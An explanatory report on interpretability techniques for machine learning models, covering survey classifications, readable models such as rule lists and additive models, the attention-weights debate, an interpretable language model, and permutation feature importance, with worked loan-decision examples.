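# Techniques for Interpreting Machine Learning Models, and the Questions They Leave Unanswered

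## What interpretability techniques are for and how they are classified

Interpretability techniques are methods for showing people what a machine learning model has learned and why it gave a particular output. Developers often turn to them after a mistake. For example, a self-driving car might fail to slow down for a fire engine stopped in the road. A recording would show its developers the mistake but not the reason for it, and without the reason they cannot tell whether to collect more pictures of stationary vehicles, change the model, or look for a fault in another part of the car. Du, Liu and Hu (2018) use this example to introduce their survey of the field, *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*.

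The reason for a model's prediction is hard to find because nobody wrote it down. A *model* is a program that computes an output from an input using stored numbers, which a training procedure has set by fitting them to examples. A *feature* is one item of the input, such as the brightness of a pixel or an applicant's income. A *prediction* is the model's output for one input, even if it isn't about the future. A model that sorts inputs into classes first computes a raw score for each class, called a *logit*, and then converts the logits into probabilities. A *gradient* is the rate at which an output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount.

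Neural networks, the kind of model behind image recognition and chatbots, do their arithmetic in stages called *layers*. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its *activations*. A *token* is the unit of text a language model handles, usually a word or a piece of one. A large network stores billions of numbers, and none of them has a label. The difficulty, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

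### What people use explanations for

Du and colleagues group the applications under validation, debugging and knowledge discovery. Validation means checking that a model relies on sound evidence. Their example is a study that used attribution, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output, to examine three question-answering models. The scores showed that the models often ignored important words in a question and relied on irrelevant ones. The researchers traced this weakness to inadequate training data. Debugging starts from an output already known to be wrong. The fire engine is such a case, and so is a picture that any person recognises at once but a network confidently gets wrong.

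Du and colleagues illustrate knowledge discovery with a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. One of its rules gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The rule was true of the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, and they had done better as a result. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) presents the same case as a near miss. The records covered 14,199 patients, and the model was meant for deciding whom to admit first. A hospital that followed the rule would have given asthma patients lower priority and withdrawn the care that had kept them alive. The explanation was correct in both accounts, but it is a discovery for someone studying treatment and reveals a fault to someone about to deploy the model.

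*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers need explanations even when they can measure errors and bias directly, because a bias metric covers only the attributes somebody thought to measure. It mentions a hospital that needed staff to type in patient data and accepted only candidates with computer programming experience, and a clerk's job for which applicants were rejected unless they mentioned floor-buffing. Neither filter involves a legally protected attribute, so a standard fairness check would have passed both. However, an investigation of hiring practices uncovered these filters, so the examples show a need for explanations but not that interpretability techniques can meet it.

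### The two axes of the 2018 survey

Du and colleagues first sort techniques by when they provide interpretability. With *intrinsic* interpretability, the builder gives the model a structure that people can read directly. The standard example is a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests on the features. With *post-hoc* explanation, someone applies a separate procedure to an existing model.

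The other axis is scope. A *global* explanation covers the model as a whole, and a *local* one covers a single prediction. The car's developers need a local explanation to find out why it failed to brake this time, and a global one to find out what the model has learned about stationary vehicles in general. The survey describes local explanations as helping users trust a prediction and global explanations as helping them trust a model.

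Combining the axes gives four categories, shown here with one example each. Attention, in the second row, is a component that computes a weight for each part of an input and combines the parts in proportion to their weights.

| Category | Example | What a person reads |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic, global | Decision tree | Every test and branch in the model |
| Intrinsic, local | Attention weights in a translation model | The weight on each source word at the moment the model produces one translated word |
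| Post-hoc, global | Permutation feature importance | The drop in accuracy after someone shuffles one feature's values across the test data |
| Post-hoc, local | Heat map over an image | A score for each region's contribution to one prediction |

The survey groups the two intrinsic categories together, so it reviews three lines of research. Researchers build intrinsic models either by adding constraints during training, such as pushing a model to use few features, or by changing the architecture so that part of it is readable. Post-hoc global methods rank the features of simpler models and, for neural networks, look for the inputs to which individual units respond most strongly. Post-hoc local methods are mostly attribution methods, which fit a simple model around one input, alter the input piece by piece, or follow gradients back from the output. Du and colleagues republished the survey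 in January 2020 in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, with the same classification.

They say the main difference between the intrinsic and post-hoc groups is a trade-off between the accuracy of the model and the fidelity of the explanation. A decision tree is its own explanation, so the explanation is exact, but the tree may predict less well than a network would. A post-hoc procedure leaves the network and its predictions unchanged, but its explanation is an approximation that may be wrong. Yang, Du and Hu (2019) draw a sharper contrast in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, where they hold that intrinsic explanations have full fidelity and that no post-hoc local explanation does.

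Researchers have objected to both halves of this trade-off. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) reject the claim that a more complex model is always more accurate. A simple model may do as well when the data are well structured and the features are good. The advantage of complex models is that they can represent more complicated relationships. The trade-off is hardly a choice for most companies. According to Madsen and colleagues, they lack the staff to design a readable model for their own problem, so they take a general-purpose network off the shelf and think about interpretability later.

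An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. A decision tree's explanations are faithful by design, because a person can read the tree from top to bottom. But many neural models that researchers call intrinsically interpretable have only one readable component, surrounded by ordinary opaque layers, so their design alone does not establish that their explanations are faithful.

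### Other ways of dividing the field

Murdoch and colleagues keep the same two axes but write "model-based" for intrinsic, "dataset-level" for global, and "prediction-level" for local. Their main addition is three standards for judging any interpretation. *Predictive accuracy* is how well the model fits the relationships in the data. *Descriptive accuracy* is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. *Relevancy* is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into its problem.

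Separating the first two standards helps with a difficulty that Du and colleagues also raise, which is that the same heat map can come from a faulty model or a faulty explanation. If a heat map for the fire-engine failure highlights the sky, the model may have relied on the sky, which is a failure of predictive accuracy and the bug the developers were looking for. Or the model may have relied on something else and the heat map is wrong, which is a failure of descriptive accuracy. Relevancy depends on the audience, since a doctor diagnosing one patient needs different information from an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race.

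Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who classified about 400 publications, define a model as explainable only with respect to the people who must understand it. They divide models into transparent ones and ones that need post-hoc explanation, and they distinguish three levels of transparency. A model is algorithmically transparent if mathematical analysis can show how it produces any output. It is decomposable if, in addition, a person can understand every input, parameter and calculation without further tools. It is simulatable if a person can also think through the whole model unaided. A short list of rules is simulatable, but a list of thousands is too long to think through, even if each rule is simple. They list six kinds of post-hoc explanation: text, visualisation, local explanation, explanation by example, simplification into a smaller model, and scores of feature relevance.

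Whether a model counts as transparent can depend on who is reading it. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability, is transparent to a statistician, but a lay audience may need charts and other post-hoc aids to follow it.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for a passive property of a model and "explainability" for actions that make its workings clear. Du and colleagues, like many others, use the two words interchangeably. A committee of the British House of Lords remarked on the confusion in 2017. This report also uses them interchangeably, since the techniques are the same under either name.

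The survey by Barez and colleagues, which covers work up to mid-2026, sorts methods by the evidence they provide, and the time at which an explanation arises plays little part. It compares four families:

- Behavioural methods examine outputs across many inputs. They are fast and cover a lot of ground but reveal nothing about the computation in between.
- Input attribution identifies which parts of an input influenced the output, without showing how the network used them.
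- Concept-based methods look for ideas that people recognise in a network's activations, or build a network that must route its computation through such ideas.
- Mechanistic methods try to establish which internal computations produce a behaviour.

To count as mechanistic, an analysis must deal with the model's internals and support causal claims with an intervention, such as switching off one component and recording what changes. Barez and colleagues place the families of techniques on a spectrum from correlational to causal. They illustrate the difference with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. A probe might classify a language model's reasoning as deceptive. Researchers would still need to intervene on the activations to find out whether the result is a false alarm, and do further work to learn why the model deceives.

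A developer can use this ordering to judge how strong a conclusion a technique can support, which the 2018 categories do not indicate. A heat map and a causal experiment on a network's internals may both be post-hoc and local, but only the experiment shows that a component affected the output. Stronger conclusions take more computing and researcher time, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that mechanistic explanations are still often incomplete.

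### Techniques that strain the 2018 scheme

The two axes are still in use. *GFGE* (2026), a paper on unifying explanation methods, lists intrinsic versus post-hoc and local versus global among the usual distinctions, and notes that hybrid methods can carry several labels at once. However, several techniques fit the scheme poorly, and one caused trouble even for the scheme's inventors.

Model extraction, or mimic learning, trains a simple model such as a decision tree to copy the outputs of a complex one. Du and colleagues classified it as intrinsic interpretability in 2018, since it produces a readable tree. But they defined post-hoc explanation as creating a second model to explain an existing one, which also describes mimic learning. A year later, Du and Hu, writing with Fan Yang, used it as their example of a post-hoc global technique. The right label depends on how the tree is used. If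 it replaces the network in a self-driving car, developers who read the tree are reading the model that drives. If the network keeps driving, the tree is an approximation and may differ from the network in the case the developers care about.

The classification of attention weights has varied even more. Du and colleagues treated them as intrinsic and local. Murdoch and colleagues put attention under modular models, in which people can interpret one part separately, and said it gives only limited insight. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025), which concerns clinical software, lists attention weights among the intrinsic methods. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, classify inspecting attention weights as post-hoc, because this involves observing a trained model without testing what the weights cause.

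Madsen and colleagues explain why attention only partly fits the intrinsic label. Attention is a weighted sum, and anyone can read the weights. But in the early attention models, the weights multiplied activations from preceding layers, which could already have mixed information from several words. A large weight at a word's position therefore doesn't prove that the word itself mattered. Kadem and Zheng describe experiments from 2019 that support this conclusion. Jain and Wallace found very different sets of attention weights that led to identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing heavily weighted tokens often had little effect. The dispute remained open in July 2026, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), partly because most of the earlier tests used models that classify text rather than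 generate it.

When a chatbot explains its own answer, the explanation fits neither the intrinsic nor the post-hoc category. The network has no readable structure, so it is not intrinsically interpretable, and no separate procedure has examined it, so the explanation is not post-hoc in the usual sense. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues included text explanations among post-hoc methods, but they meant systems that learn to generate explanations of a model's results. Madsen and colleagues treat self-explaining models as a separate paradigm. The same stored numbers produce both the answer and the explanation, so the explanation could in principle draw on everything that went into the answer. However, training steers explanations toward what human annotators consider good, and the annotators cannot see the computation. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues found little evidence that such explanations described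 the model's actual reasoning.

Training-data attribution, which traces a behaviour to the training examples that contributed to it, also fits poorly into the newer classification schemes. The 2018 survey defines a local explanation as a score for each input feature, which doesn't cover a list of training examples. Barez and colleagues exclude attribution from mechanistic analysis because it explains behaviour through the data rather than the network's internal computation. They still review it because researchers increasingly combine the two, using an analysis of the internals to suggest where a behaviour came from and a search of the training data to check the suggestion. Attribution can also help developers fix a model. Murdoch and colleagues describe researchers who used such a method to find and correct mislabelled training examples, after which accuracy on test data rose. Similarly,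 if photographs of parked fire engines had been labelled as buildings, the car's developers would learn more from seeing those photographs than from a heat map.

### A loan model to calculate by hand

Outside the laboratory the person who wants a reason is often the subject of the decision. Du and colleagues use a refused mortgage as their example when they turn to explanations for lay users. An invented lender with a very small model makes the same situation concrete. The model has three features and computes a score z:

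z = 0.05 × income − 0.05 × debt ratio − 0.5 × late payments

Income is in thousands, the debt ratio is in percent, and late payments are a count. The lender approves the loan if z is at least 0 and refuses it otherwise. It refused applicant A but approved B, who lives next door to A. The last row shows the lender's average applicant.

| | Income (thousands) | Debt ratio (%) | Late payments | z | Decision |
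|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 40 | 40 | 1 | −0.5 | Refused |
| Neighbour B | 50 | 30 | 1 | +0.5 | Approved |
| Average applicant | 45 | 35 | 0 | +0.5 | Approved |

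## Models built so that people can read them

The invented lender's loan model is readable because it has few features and adds up their effects, but its formula still takes some care to read. The weight on late payments is ten times the weight on income only because the lender counts income in thousands. One late payment lowers the score by 0.5, and so does a fall of 10,000 in income. Du and colleagues warn that weights are misleading when features have different scales, and that no one can understand a linear model with very many features. Hospital records can have thousands of features, so people who want a readable model usually constrain it during training.

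### Sparsity, rule lists and monotonic constraints

A *sparse* model uses few features. The standard way to get one is the lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. It chooses the weights β that minimise

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

Here n is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the outcome of example i, and xᵢⱼ is its value for feature j. The first part measures how badly the model fits the data. The second part adds a penalty for each weight in proportion to its size, and the builder sets the penalty's strength, λ. Suppose three features have the same scale and no correlation with each other, and their best weights without a penalty are 0.50, −0.40 and 0.08. With λ at 0.10, the lasso moves each weight 0.10 towards zero and stops if it gets there. The results are 0.40, −0.30 and 0, so the third feature drops out. The drawback is that the two remaining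 weights are closer to zero than the ones that fit the data best.

The same idea works for rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, minimises the share of misclassified examples plus λ times the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, the model gains another rule only if the rule removes at least one percentage point of error. An algorithm called CORELS solved this problem in under a minute for criminal records from Broward County, Florida, and produced this list:

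1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin compares the list with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, but the two had similar rates of true and false positives on the Florida data. More factors also create more chances for error, because staff type them in by hand. If staff enter each factor wrong 1% of the time, independently, about 73% of forms with 130 factors will contain at least one error.

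A rule list is a lopsided decision tree in which each test either gives an answer or passes the case on to the next test. Du and colleagues describe pruning methods that favour long, deep trees over wide, balanced ones. Most tree-building programs add one test at a time and never revise earlier ones. Rudin says that such programs may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate, which makes the problem seem to need a complicated model.

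A *monotonic constraint* fixes the direction of a feature's effect. For example, a lender could require that a model's score never falls when income rises and everything else stays the same. Training then rules out any model that breaks the requirement, even one that fits the data slightly better. The constraint is most useful when examples are scarce and a chance pattern could otherwise set the direction.

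### Additive models and the asthma pattern

In a weighted sum every effect is a straight line, so an extra year of age adds as much risk at 30 as at 80. A *generalised additive model* replaces each weight with a curve that it learns from the data:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a baseline, and fⱼ is the curve for feature j. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, g usually converts p to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The model only adds its terms together, so a reader can study one curve at a time.

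In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model of this type on the pneumonia records. They gave it 46 features and added ten terms for pairs of features. A reader can view each of these pair terms as a heat map. Each curve averages zero over the training data, so a positive value means the feature raises the patient's risk above the baseline. The curve for age is flat at −0.27 from 18 to 50, crosses zero at about 70, and reaches +0.35 at 86.

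The baseline log odds are about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of death. If every other term is zero, a 40-year-old has log odds of −2.47, or a 7.8% chance of dying, and an 86-year-old has log odds of −1.85, or a 13.6% chance. Age also appears in a pair term with cancer, which makes its effect slightly harder to read.

On the age curve, risk jumps at 67, which Caruana and colleagues tentatively link to retirement and changes in health insurance. Risk appears to fall after 100, which they attribute to the small number of patients that old. Caruana's later slides, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), correct the fall with a monotonic constraint.

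The model also gave asthma a negative score, the same pattern that a rule-learning program had found in the mid-1990s during the original pneumonia project. The project's doctors thought the rule was probably true of the data, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary hosted by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. One reason was that asthma patients received aggressive treatment, usually in intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

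The pattern was an unsafe guide to admissions because a model trained on the records estimates the risk of death given the treatment that patients received, while a hospital deciding whom to admit needs the risk for a patient it sends home. Asthma patients had a low risk of death with the treatment they received, but their risk would have been high if they had been sent home. Testing the model on held-out patients would not reveal the problem, since those patients had received the same care. Collecting data on what happens without that care would mean withholding treatment from people who need it.

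The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. The team could have corrected how the network handled asthma, but it couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually aggressive care. The team therefore chose logistic regression.

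In the additive model, an expert can delete the asthma curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Because the curve averages zero, deleting it does not bias the other predictions. Removing asthma from the data and retraining would instead shift the curves of correlated features, which might absorb part of the pattern.

The curves showed other problems too. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The heart-rate curve was flat from 40 to 120, and Caruana and colleagues found that the data contained no readings in that range. Apparently, hospital staff had recorded normal heart rates as 0.

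Even when an additive model is too large to read as a whole, people can still see exactly how it reached a single prediction. The same team trained one to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features and over 4,000 terms. That was too many to read, so the researchers sorted the terms by how much each raised a given patient's risk and read the top six. These showed that one high-risk patient had been admitted 19 times in a year and that another had received large doses of several chemotherapy drugs.

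### Copying a complex model into a simple one

If a company already has a complex model, it can try to extract a readable copy. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect inputs, such as past loan applications.
2. Run the complex model on each input and record its answers.
3. Fit a decision tree to those answers, ignoring what happened to the real loans.
4. Run both models on fresh inputs and measure how often they agree.

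The complex model can label any number of inputs, so the builder can also create new ones for parts of the tree with too few examples. Du and colleagues describe researchers who used this technique, a form of active learning, to prevent overfitting when they trained a tree to imitate a neural network.

Suppose an outsider copies the invented lender's model and gets a tree with a single test, which approves anyone with an income of at least 45,000. The tree's decisions match the lender's for applicant A, neighbour B and the average applicant. Applicant C has an income of 60,000, a debt ratio of 50% and two late payments. The lender's model scores C at 3 − 2.5 − 1 = −0.5, which means a refusal, but the tree approves C. The tree therefore can't explain why the lender refused C.

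Rudin argues that even 90% agreement between explanations and the model they explain is too low, because one explanation in ten is then wrong. An average also doesn't show where the disagreements occur, which may be on rare inputs such as a stopped fire engine.

The tree's reason may also not be correct when its answer matches the lender's. The tree refuses applicant A because A's income is below 45,000. But if A's debt ratio had been 30% instead of 40%, the lender's score would have been exactly 0, and the lender would have approved the loan. The tree leaves debt out, so A would not learn that reducing it could have helped. Comparing the two models' answers for A would not reveal the omission, because both are refusals.

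The same problem arises with correlated features. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model gave weight to race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Because race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, a copy like this could use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS had computed without it. Rudin argues that nobody can tell from the copy whether COMPAS uses race, but doesn't claim to know that it ignores race. Rudin suggests calling such copies "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

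Du and colleagues are more optimistic, and say that a close enough copy will reflect the complex model's statistical properties and predict about as well. But an owner with a copy that good could use it instead of the original. The weaknesses of copies matter when the complex model is still used, and they also apply to methods such as LIME, which fit a simple copy to the complex model's predictions near a single input.

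### Whether readable models are less accurate

A readable model is worth using in place of a complex one only if it predicts well enough. Du and colleagues say that interpretability constraints often reduce accuracy. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, particularly for structured data (tables whose columns have a natural meaning). Most decisions about credit, bail and hospital admission use this kind of data.

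Rudin bases part of her case on experience. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The researchers gained much more by reading their models to find and correct errors in the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. An additive model by Rudin and colleagues won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between interpretable models and explained black boxes on FICO's data.

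Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. For a finite dataset, there are usually many different models with nearly the same accuracy, called the *Rashomon set*. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This would explain why accurate readable models turn up in so many fields, but it doesn't guarantee one for a particular dataset, and finding one can be computationally hard. Rudin accepts that readable models take more computing and expert time, but argues that when the stakes are high, the consequences of a flawed model outweigh this extra effort.

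Caruana and colleagues start from the opposite premise, that logistic regression and single decision trees are often significantly less accurate than complex models. The 0.77 against 0.86 in the early pneumonia project supports this. But on the pneumonia dataset they used, their additive model had the highest AUC, at 0.857, against 0.849 for the best complex model. The loss of accuracy therefore depends a good deal on which readable model is compared.

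*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports similar results from a larger test of six methods on 40 datasets, 16 of them synthetic.

| Method | What it builds | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | Additive model with some pair terms | 0.9188 |
| LightGBM | Large collection of trees | 0.9174 |
| XGBoost | Large collection of trees | 0.9168 |
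| RuleFit | Weighted sum of rules and features | 0.9118 |
| The paper's two new methods | More compact readable models | 0.9105 and 0.9048 |

The additive model was as accurate as the complex ones, while the more compact models were less accurate. This supports Rudin's view for tabular data, but how far depends on what "readable" means. A person can check an additive model one curve at a time but may be unable to think through the whole of it. The models that come closer to allowing that scored up to 1.4 AUC points below the best model.

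*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 real datasets and found that the ones that explicitly search for sparse models took significantly longer to train, as one would expect from Rudin's argument.

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require companies to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. Either requirement would work against a commercial incentive, because a model made of three rules would be harder to sell than COMPAS.

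The argument is harder to extend to images and text, where single pixels and words mean little. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from, but harder to train.

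### The dispute over attention weights

In language models, attention weights were for some years the best-known candidate for a built-in explanation. Unlike a decision tree trained to copy a model, they are part of the model's own computation. Du and colleagues give the example of a network that writes captions for photographs. When its attention weights are drawn over a photograph, they shift from region to region as the network produces each word. In two 2019 papers, researchers disagreed about whether such pictures explain anything.

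In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is deleted. The attention weights often correlated only weakly with these measures. Jain and Wallace also concluded from the alternative weights mentioned earlier that if two conflicting heat maps fit the same answer, a reader has no grounds for treating either as the reason for it.

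In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each input and left the rest of the network alone, so no trained model had produced the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to give the same predictions with different weights. How far the weights could differ depended on the dataset. They then passed the weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. This network predicted better with the original weights than with the alternatives, which suggests that the original weights carried information about which words mattered.

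They also argued that a second explanation shows only that the first is not unique, so the first may still be *an* explanation. On some datasets, though, a model with equal weights on every word did almost as well as one with learned weights, so attention could not explain much there.

Both sides agreed that the network multiplied by the weights it displayed. But earlier layers can mix words, so the word on the heat map is an unreliable label for what the weight multiplied. An additive loan model avoids this problem because the label "income" describes exactly what goes into the curve. A language model's internal quantities have no ready-made labels, so its designers have to create them.

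### Language models designed to be interpretable

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey attempts to build such models in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They count a design as intrinsic if the model uses its readable parts to compute the output, so that changing those parts changes the output. They identify five design principles, each with a drawback.

| Principle | Example | Main cost |
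|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency: each operation has a clear mathematical meaning | Networks made of one-variable curves that people can plot | Less flexible and slower to train |
| Concept alignment: internal quantities match human concepts | Concept bottlenecks, which predict named concepts first and compute the output from them | Needs labels, and may discard information that no concept covers |
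| Representational decomposability: separate factors stay separate | Backpack models, which give each word several fixed "sense" vectors and add them up | Hard to enforce without supervision or loss of flexibility |
| Explicit modularisation: different modules handle different inputs | Mixtures of experts, where a router chooses which modules to run | Routing complicates training |
| Latent sparsity: training leaves few active connections | Transformers, the standard language-model architecture, with most weights set to zero | Inefficient on current hardware and hard to scale |

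A design can follow one of these principles and still be hard to understand. Gao and colleagues note that each feature in a sparse network may mix several meanings, and that researchers have no agreed measure of how readable a design is. Gao and colleagues also report that researchers had tried most designs only at small or moderate scale.

A larger attempt followed in August 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. It produces text in blocks of 64 tokens, filling in blanks within each block. Just before the final step, where an ordinary model turns its activations into logits, Steerling-8B first rewrites them as a sum. The logit of every possible token then splits exactly into three parts:

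logit = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + residual

The labelled concepts come from a library of over 33,000 topics and styles, which the company built by having language models tag and name passages of text. The model learns about three times as many unlabelled concepts by itself. The residual is whatever the concepts do not capture. At most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts can contribute to a given token, so a reader has at most 160 contributions and the residual to examine. The structure resembles that of an additive model, with concepts in place of features.

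To test the labels, the researchers showed people lists of words typical of a concept. In 55% of ratings, participants found a recognisable idea in the list, and in 17% they judged it to be noise. Other people scored names for the same lists without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and the human-written names 3.50, but this second test covered only 34 concepts.

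To estimate how much the concept layer reduces performance, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained left-to-right and block-filling models with and without it, across a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that the layer lowers performance by a small, fixed amount regardless of scale. The smallest models are a poor guide, however, because the concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and about 4% in an 8-billion-parameter one. The researchers acknowledge that this difference probably makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is.

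Steerling-8B compares less favourably with other companies' models. Before instruction training, it averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, all released by early 2025, ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%, with a mean of about 58%. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, while five such models averaged about 45%. The other models used different data and 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap does not show the effect of interpretability alone. The researchers blame some of the early weaknesses on a poor training schedule and too little mathematics and code.

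One of their design decisions bears directly on the trade-off. Removing the residual would have forced every output to pass entirely through the concepts, but in a small trial this hurt performance enough that they kept it. In the final model, about 89% of the logit, measured by the size of its parts, comes from concepts. That figure includes unlabelled concepts, so it does not show how much of an output comes from concepts a reader could name.

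A user can also amplify or suppress a concept and see how the text changes. After the initial training, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers amplified them, and steering lowered the quality of the text. Further training with concepts deliberately switched on reduced both problems. The model can also retrieve training passages similar to an output, though the researchers say that similarity does not show that a passage caused the output.

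The exact sum covers only the last step of the computation. A reader can see how much a concept added to a token's logit, but an ordinary opaque transformer determined how active that concept was. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues do not claim that the whole model is understandable. They also warn that a concept may encode information that its name doesn't mention. If a concept labelled "sports" has also absorbed information about gender, the list will give the concept's contribution correctly, but a reader checking for gender bias will not see from the label that gender is involved.

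## Scoring how much each input mattered

Most models in use have neither readable curves nor labelled concepts, and their owners rarely want to replace them. Developers can still measure how much each input affects the output. They can do this for the whole model, to learn which inputs it depends on, or for one prediction, such as the decision to refuse applicant A.

### Permutation importance

The best-known score for a whole model is *permutation importance*, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. It needs a trained model and test examples with known outcomes:

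1. Measure the model's accuracy on the test examples.
2. Shuffle one feature's values among the examples and leave everything else in place.
3. Measure the accuracy again. The drop is the feature's importance.
4. Put the values back and repeat with the next feature.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write the importance of feature j as

VIⱼ = Σᵢ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ′)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

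Here f is the model, yᵢ is the true outcome for example i, and L measures the error of a prediction. The input xᵢ′ is xᵢ with the value of feature j shuffled.

Suppose the invented lender made correct decisions on four applicants: A, B, C and a fourth, D, whose figures match the average applicant's. Shuffling their incomes once might give this result:

| | Income (thousands) | Shuffled income | z before | z after | Decision after |
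|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 40 | 60 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Approved (wrong) |
| Neighbour B | 50 | 40 | +0.5 | 0 | Approved |
| Applicant C | 60 | 45 | −0.5 | −1.25 | Refused |
| Applicant D | 45 | 50 | +0.5 | +0.75 | Approved |

Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, so this shuffle gives income an importance of 25 percentage points. With only four applicants, a different shuffle could easily give a different figure, so in practice people use a large test set and average over several shuffles.

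The method works for almost any model and requires one run through the test data for each shuffle of each feature. Du and colleagues add that the features don't have to be on a common scale, which avoids the trouble with comparing weights. For large collections of decision trees, they also list scores that need no shuffling, such as how often the trees split on a feature.

### Features that duplicate each other

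Permutation importance becomes hard to interpret when features carry the same information. Suppose a second lender's model approves an application if at least two of three conditions hold: annual income is over 45,000, monthly pay is over 3,750, and the debt ratio is under 35%. The first two conditions are equivalent, so together they determine every decision. The lender tests the model on 100 applications, half of them from people who earn over 45,000, and every decision is correct. The debt condition agrees with the income condition in 90 of them.

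Shuffling annual income gives about 50 applicants an income on the wrong side of the line. Their income and monthly pay now disagree, so the model uses the debt ratio, which gives the right answer for about 45 of them, and accuracy falls by only 5 points. Shuffling monthly pay also lowers accuracy by 5 points. But if the lender shuffles both columns together, so that each applicant receives someone else's matching pair, about 50 decisions are wrong and accuracy falls by 50 points. The separate scores make earnings look unimportant, even though the model uses them to decide every application.

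*Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a worked example in the documentation for the programming library scikit-learn, shows the same effect on real data. A random forest (a large collection of decision trees) classified breast cancer cases with about 97% accuracy. Shuffling any one feature lowered its accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, as if no feature mattered. The suggested remedy is to group the correlated features, keep one from each group and train again. The new forest was also about 97% accurate, but its scores describe only that forest, so they don't help a developer who has to explain the old one.

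That developer can instead shuffle each group of features together. *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS--WISE photometric classification* (2026) applies this to a model that classifies objects in sky surveys. Three features describing an object's size scored 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0005 separately, but 0.0021 as a group, three times their sum. This was still far below the score of 0.5312 for redshift, the stretching of an object's light. In a model trained without redshift, the size group scored 0.1422, so a feature's importance depends on which other features the model has.

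Hooker and Mentch describe the opposite error, in which correlated features look too important. They simulated an outcome that depends on ten features with known weights, and made two of the features, each with a weight of 1, strongly correlated. In random forests and neural networks, these two ranked above three other features with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear models trained on the same data gave the correct order.

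This happens because shuffling creates combinations that don't occur in the data. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The model wasn't trained on any pregnant men, so its prediction for them may be far off, and the resulting error raises pregnancy's importance score. Duplicate features can therefore score too low because the model can still use the other copy, or too high because the altered inputs are impossible, and which effect is larger depends on the model.

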